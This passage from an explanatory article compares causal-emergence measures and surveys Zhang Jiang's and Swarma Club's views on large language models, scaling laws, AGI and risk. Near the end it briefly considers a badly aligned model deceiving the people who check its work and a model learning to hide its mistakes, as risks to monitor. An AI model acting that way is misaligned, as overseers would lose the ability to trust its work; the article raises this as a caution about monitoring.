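A worse problem is that the group's definition gives pure noise a higher score for clear emergence than the original example. If each of four states leads to all four with equal probability, the current state has no effect on the future. The singular values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so clear emergence is 0.75. The formula in effect gives a high score to merging everything into one state, the trivial summary that Zhang and Liu had to rule out for NIS.

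Hoel offers a fix in his 2025 revision of the theory. He calls the SVD method a precise way to estimate the gain in EI, but drops the first singular value because it is at least 1 in every such system and so carries no information about causes. He then subtracts the average of the remaining values from the largest of them. The table shows the scores the published formulas give for three small systems.

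| Measure of emergence | Four-state example | With 0.34 and 0.33 | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in EI | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits | 0 |
| SVD, clear | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| SVD, vague, cut-off 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| SVD, Hoel's version | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Hoel's 2025 measure | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 |

The larger change in Hoel's revision is that it follows a path from the detailed description to coarser ones and records how much each step adds to the score, instead of looking for one best scale. Hoel calls the spread of these gains "emergent complexity". In one pair of eight-state systems, it is 1.67 bits for the system where most of the gain comes at the coarsest step and 2.07 bits for the one where intermediate groupings contribute more. This approach suits brains and computers better than choosing a single scale, because people usefully describe them at several levels. The result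 still depends on which path the modeller follows, and the number of possible scales still becomes enormous in large systems.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) take a different approach in *Reconciling emergences*. Their practical test measures how well a macro-variable predicts its own future, then subtracts how well each part predicts that future on its own. A positive result is enough to establish emergence in their sense, but a negative result is inconclusive, because if ten parts carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times.

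Yang and colleagues ran this test on macro-variables that NIS+ had found. The results were negative throughout for the flocks and the brain scans, which they count in favour of NIS+. But flocking birds and neighbouring brain regions carry a lot of overlapping information, so negative results were likely whether or not there was emergence. The comparison shows that NIS+ gives an answer more often, but not that the answer is correct.

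The approaches also differ in what they can show from data. Yuan and colleagues object that ordinary mutual information, on which the Rosas test relies, changes when a system receives different inputs, whereas EI is a property of the transition matrix. This is an advantage for studying how a system would respond to interventions, but it may be a drawback for describing what a brain actually does, since EI gives equal weight to states the brain never enters. According to the review *Greater than the parts*, the Rosas approach can handle fairly large systems if the researcher already has a macro-variable in mind, but the full calculation needed without one is not feasible for data with as many variables as brain scans. Yang and colleagues suggest that NIS+ could supply the macro-variable.

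Another family of measures, dynamical independence, counts a macro-variable as emergent if micro-level details don't help predict it. Yang and colleagues note that researchers had applied it only to linear systems. Zhang's group has also studied linear systems. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems*, a 2024 paper by Liu, Yuan and Zhang, extends EI to continuous states.

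*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (November 2026) presents a mathematical framework in which EI and SVD reversibility are special cases. Their scores still aren't interchangeable, and the paper's authors write that the measures "address different questions". The noise example supports this, since it shows no emergence by one measure and plenty by the other.

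## Large models, AGI and risk: Zhang's views since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and "emergence" soon became a popular word for the unexpected abilities of large language models. Zhang had by then spent years studying emergence in other systems. In the 2024 survey he co-wrote, Yuan and colleagues ask how language models suddenly show new abilities, alongside two much older questions: how the first living cell arose from colliding molecules, and how a sense of "I" arises from neurons. They don't explain the language models' new abilities.

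### Emergent abilities and causal emergence

An emergent ability is a skill reported to appear in a language model only above a certain size. For example, small and mid-sized models fail at long multiplication, while a larger one gets many of the answers right. Researchers identify emergent abilities by comparing models of different sizes, whereas they identify causal emergence by comparing two descriptions of one system. The four-state example has causal emergence but no skills, and a model could learn to multiply even if no coarse description of its workings had a higher EI than the detailed one.

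The two could still be connected in some models. If a network always gives the same output for the same input, it has no randomness for coarse-graining to average out, so any gain in EI has to come from reducing degeneracy, for example by merging states that lead to the same next state. Suppose the first three of the four states always lead to state 1, and the fourth stays put. EI is again 0.81 bits, and merging the first three again raises it to 1 bit. A language model that treats many wordings of a question alike may have this kind of structure, but experiments would be needed to show whether the structure appears at the same model size as a new skill. Yuan and colleagues think it reasonable to expect abrupt changes in causal emergence as a system's key parameters vary, but they don't name model size as one of those parameters.

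Researchers also disagree about whether the jumps in ability are real. Suppose the answer to a question has ten digits and the scorer accepts only a perfect answer. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 0.1% on such questions. At 80% per digit the score is about 11%, and at 95% it is 60%, so steady progress on digits looks like a sudden jump. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford showed that many reported jumps smooth out under scores that give partial credit. Later experiments found skills that stay at chance level until a model's general prediction error falls below a threshold, even with gradual scoring, so the choice of score probably doesn't explain all of the jumps.

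### 规模法则 and the training laws

Zhang's book 规模法则：探索从细胞到城市的普适规律 ("Scaling Laws: Exploring Universal Laws from Cells to Cities") came out in July 2023. It covers power laws that relate the size of an organism, city or firm to some measure of the whole. According to the blurb on his *Publications* page, the book reinterprets major findings from *Scale*, by the physicist Geoffrey West, and adds reasoning and technical details that West left out.

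The best-known example in West's book is Kleiber's law, by which an animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power 3/4. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses about 1,000 times as much energy, so each gram of it uses a tenth as much. West and two ecologists explain the exponent by the branching of blood vessels. In simplified form, the argument is:

1. An animal has N capillaries, which are the same size in a mouse and a whale. If the vessels at every level of branching have the same total cross-section, that cross-section grows as N.
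2. The capillaries together serve a volume proportional to N. The longest vessels have to cross that volume, so their length grows as N^(1/3).
3. Blood volume is roughly cross-section times length, or N^(4/3).
4. If blood is a fixed share of body mass M, then N grows as M^(3/4), and so does the energy that the capillaries deliver.

Some biologists dispute both the exponent and the derivation, but the argument connects a law about whole animals to the layout of their parts. Zhang describes his own scaling research similarly, as a search for patterns in whole systems that may give some insight into the underlying mechanisms.

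Language models follow power laws too. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a model's prediction error falls roughly as its number of parameters to the power −0.076, provided that data and computing power don't limit it. Ten times as many parameters cut the error by about 16%.

Zhang's page doesn't compare these laws with those of animals and cities. Zhang Zhang, a doctoral student at Beijing Normal University, came closer to that comparison in a June 2024 talk on large models as complex systems. In its notice for the talk, Swarma Club describes scaling laws and emergent behaviour as phenomena that large neural networks share with complex systems.

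The laws are similar in form, since in both cases a simple formula predicts something about the whole without tracking the parts, but their causes are probably different. One explanation of the training laws, from a paper by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues on the talk's reading list, is based on how well examples cover the space of possible inputs. If the data vary in d independent ways, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes about 2^d times as many examples, so progress is slow when d is large. The explanation for animals instead involves how blood is supplied to the body. Engineers can also get a different curve by changing a model's design or data, whereas an animal cannot change its arteries.

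A law about average error also doesn't predict particular skills. Similarly, Kleiber's law estimates an elephant's energy use fairly well, but it couldn't have been used to predict that elephants have trunks.

### Causality, world models and AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) cites Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who defines it as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can. OpenAI defines it as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

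Below its Chinese translation of Mitchell's essay, Swarma Club recommends a course by Zhang whose title means "Foundations of Third-Generation AI: From Differentiable Programming to Causal Inference". Differentiable programming means writing programs whose parts can all learn by gradient training, as GGN's do. The title suggests that Zhang considers causal inference part of the next stage of AI, though it isn't evidence that he thinks it will lead to AGI.

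Yuan and colleagues connect causal emergence with causal representation learning, which tries to find the variables and causes behind raw data. In their example, a robot arm moves coloured blocks while a program receives only images. A program that learns correlations between pixels may fail when the lighting changes. It has a better chance if it learns where the arm and blocks are and how the arm moves them, because the way the arm moves the blocks doesn't depend on the lighting.

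In causal emergence terms, the positions are macro-variables, the rule of movement is the macro-dynamics, and the network that turns images into positions does the coarse-graining. EI measures the strength of the causal rule.

World models provide the connection to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. A world model predicts how an environment will change, so a program can compare the likely results of several actions before taking one. Predicting a few macro-variables takes less computation than predicting every pixel, which would use much of the effort on shadows and reflections. Yuan and colleagues suggest that maximizing EI could help these programs learn causes more efficiently.

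They also point out where the match fails. Causal representation learning assumes that a real mechanism produced the data, while a macro-variable may be only a convenient summary. Work on causal emergence also ignores hidden common causes. Suppose rain fills a ditch beside an ant colony and keeps the ants in the nest for the next few hours. A program that records the ditch but not the rain may learn that full ditches keep ants at home. Its predictions could be good for years, but it would wrongly predict that draining the ditch would bring the ants out.

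A program that only observes data may never discover this mistake, because different causal structures can fit the same data equally well, but a program that can drain the ditch can test for it. This is a good reason to combine causal learning with reinforcement learning. It also applies to language models, which developers now train on tasks that involve running code, checking the result and trying again.

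Language models have since become capable of long programming jobs and original mathematics, although developers don't train them to maximize EI. Evidently, explicit causal representations, like explicit graphs, aren't needed to get that far. The models may have learned a good deal about causes anyway, from text and from the results of their own actions. Yuan and colleagues promise better generalization to unfamiliar conditions, which is a more modest aim than AGI. Results from NIS+ on small simulated systems support this claim, but the researchers would need to show a similar benefit in a large model that already generalizes fairly well.

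### The reading groups

Swarma Club has run several reading groups on these subjects since ChatGPT. Zhang helped to start only one of the four below.

| Reading group | Began | Organizers | Zhang's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | September 2023 | Yue Yutao, Shen Macheng, Xu Bowen | Not an organizer |
| Free energy and reinforcement learning | March 2024 | Mou Muyun, He Zhen, Zhang Dexiang | Not an organizer |
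| AI by Complexity | June 2024 | You Yizhuang, Liu Yu, Zhang Zhang, Mou Muyun, Yang Mingzhe, Tian Yang | Not an organizer, but Yang belongs to his research group |
| Agent modelling with large models | July 2025 | Gao Dehua, Xue Xiao, Zhang Jiang, Zeng Li | Co-organizer |

The AGI group covered the definition of intelligence, language models, robots, the future of society and AI safety. Its safety topic included alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to Swarma Club's notice for the sixth session, Shen planned to approach this through robots. A robot can follow a person's instructions only if it divides the world into roughly the same concepts as people do. Shen wanted machines to learn such concepts without people having to collect data and design rewards.

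The free-energy group studied world models alongside a theory that perception and action both reduce the mismatch between an organism's internal model and the world. Mou, one of the group's organizers, also co-wrote the 2024 survey. The organizers of "AI by Complexity" had the more practical aim of measuring how "good" a complex system is and using the answer to design better AI.

The group Zhang co-organized focused on agents, here meaning simulated people or organizations that interact. In older simulations they follow fixed rules, but a language model can let them negotiate in ordinary language, remember what happened and change their plans. The organizers asked what new social phenomena would emerge from these interactions, and how the simulations might change research in finance, psychology, management and military affairs.

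In its announcement, Swarma Club calls the result a "high-fidelity social simulator". The reading list is less one-sided, with both a simulation of world wars and a paper on how language models used in place of human participants can misrepresent identity groups and flatten the differences within them. If simulated voters all reason like the same model, their consensus may reflect that model more than real voters.

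### Risk and control

Swarma Club also addresses risk in one sentence of the agents announcement. It suggests that researchers could explain the strategies and motives of large models, and guard against safety and ethical risks that might be irreversible, by watching agents cooperate, compete, learn and correct themselves. Zhang was one of the four organizers, but the announcement is unsigned, so the wording may not be his.

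Neither Zhang's *Publications* page nor the Chinese digest of the survey contains a statement by him on loss of control, alignment or how people should live with advanced AI, though he may have discussed these elsewhere. It is therefore unclear whether he has moved away from the 2016 book's view of harmonious co-evolution. He still lists the book with its original blurb, but that doesn't show he would defend it today.

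Other people at the club have been more explicit. Xu, who translated Mitchell's essay, added a reply dated 23 March 2024. Mitchell discusses the fear that an AI system told to make paper clips might turn everything on Earth into them. She contrasts this with human goals, which come from both needs and culture. Xu argues that the paper-clip story doesn't apply to AGI, and that AGI needn't lead to human extinction, because a general system should have many goals, learned from its environment and sometimes in conflict.

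Xu is right that extinction doesn't follow from the definition of AGI. But having many goals isn't much of a safeguard, because people have many goals and still often harm one another. A system that learns its goals from its environment may also learn some that nobody intended.

At a forum in Zhuhai in January 2025, Lu Chaochao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory explained large models' flaws in terms closer to Zhang's research. In an abstract printed by Swarma Club and its partners, Lu attributes the models' hallucinations, poor interpretability and safety problems to weak causal reasoning, and proposes to strengthen it. Swarma Research helped organize the forum, but Zhang wasn't on the programme.

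This might well reduce some errors. For example, a model that understands what a drug does to the body is less likely to recommend a dangerous combination by mistake. But better causal reasoning doesn't improve a model's aims, and it could make a badly aligned model more dangerous, because deceiving the people who check its work requires predicting what they will notice and how they will react.

### Could a measure of emergence give warning?

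Yuan and colleagues call for methods that detect emergent patterns early and perhaps give warning of them. They have typhoons, traffic jams and social unrest in mind, not AI models. This raises the question of whether the same approach could warn developers that a model is about to acquire an unexpected ability.

Yang Mingzhe, first author of the NIS+ paper, gave a talk for "AI by Complexity" on using causal emergence to study neural networks. Swarma Club's published reading list includes a 2020 paper by Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel, who track the EI of a network's layers through training to show how its causal structure changes. But they used small feed-forward networks, and a change in EI during training isn't yet a warning of a new ability.

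A language model is much harder to measure. Its next word depends on all the preceding text, so the state must include that text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, even a text of ten pieces has about 10^47 possible versions, far too many for a transition matrix. NIS+ avoids that problem, but it scores a summary by its average prediction error. Dangerous behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations adds almost nothing to that average and may be missing from the data.

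A warning would also have to be specific enough to act on. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that current methods give one measure for a whole system and need further development to find causal relationships between particular variables. A developer couldn't tell from a sudden rise in the score whether a model had learned to multiply or to hide its mistakes.

A fair test would calculate the score at many stages of a model's training, before anyone checked for the skill. The score would have to predict when the skill would appear more accurately than ordinary prediction error does, without too many false alarms. The experiments on epidemics, flocks and brain scans don't test this.

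Simulated societies may be an easier place to start. Researchers can record every message between agents, rerun a simulation with one agent changed, and use prices or votes as macro-variables without discovering them first. They could then check whether an emergence score changes before a market crash or only once prices are falling.
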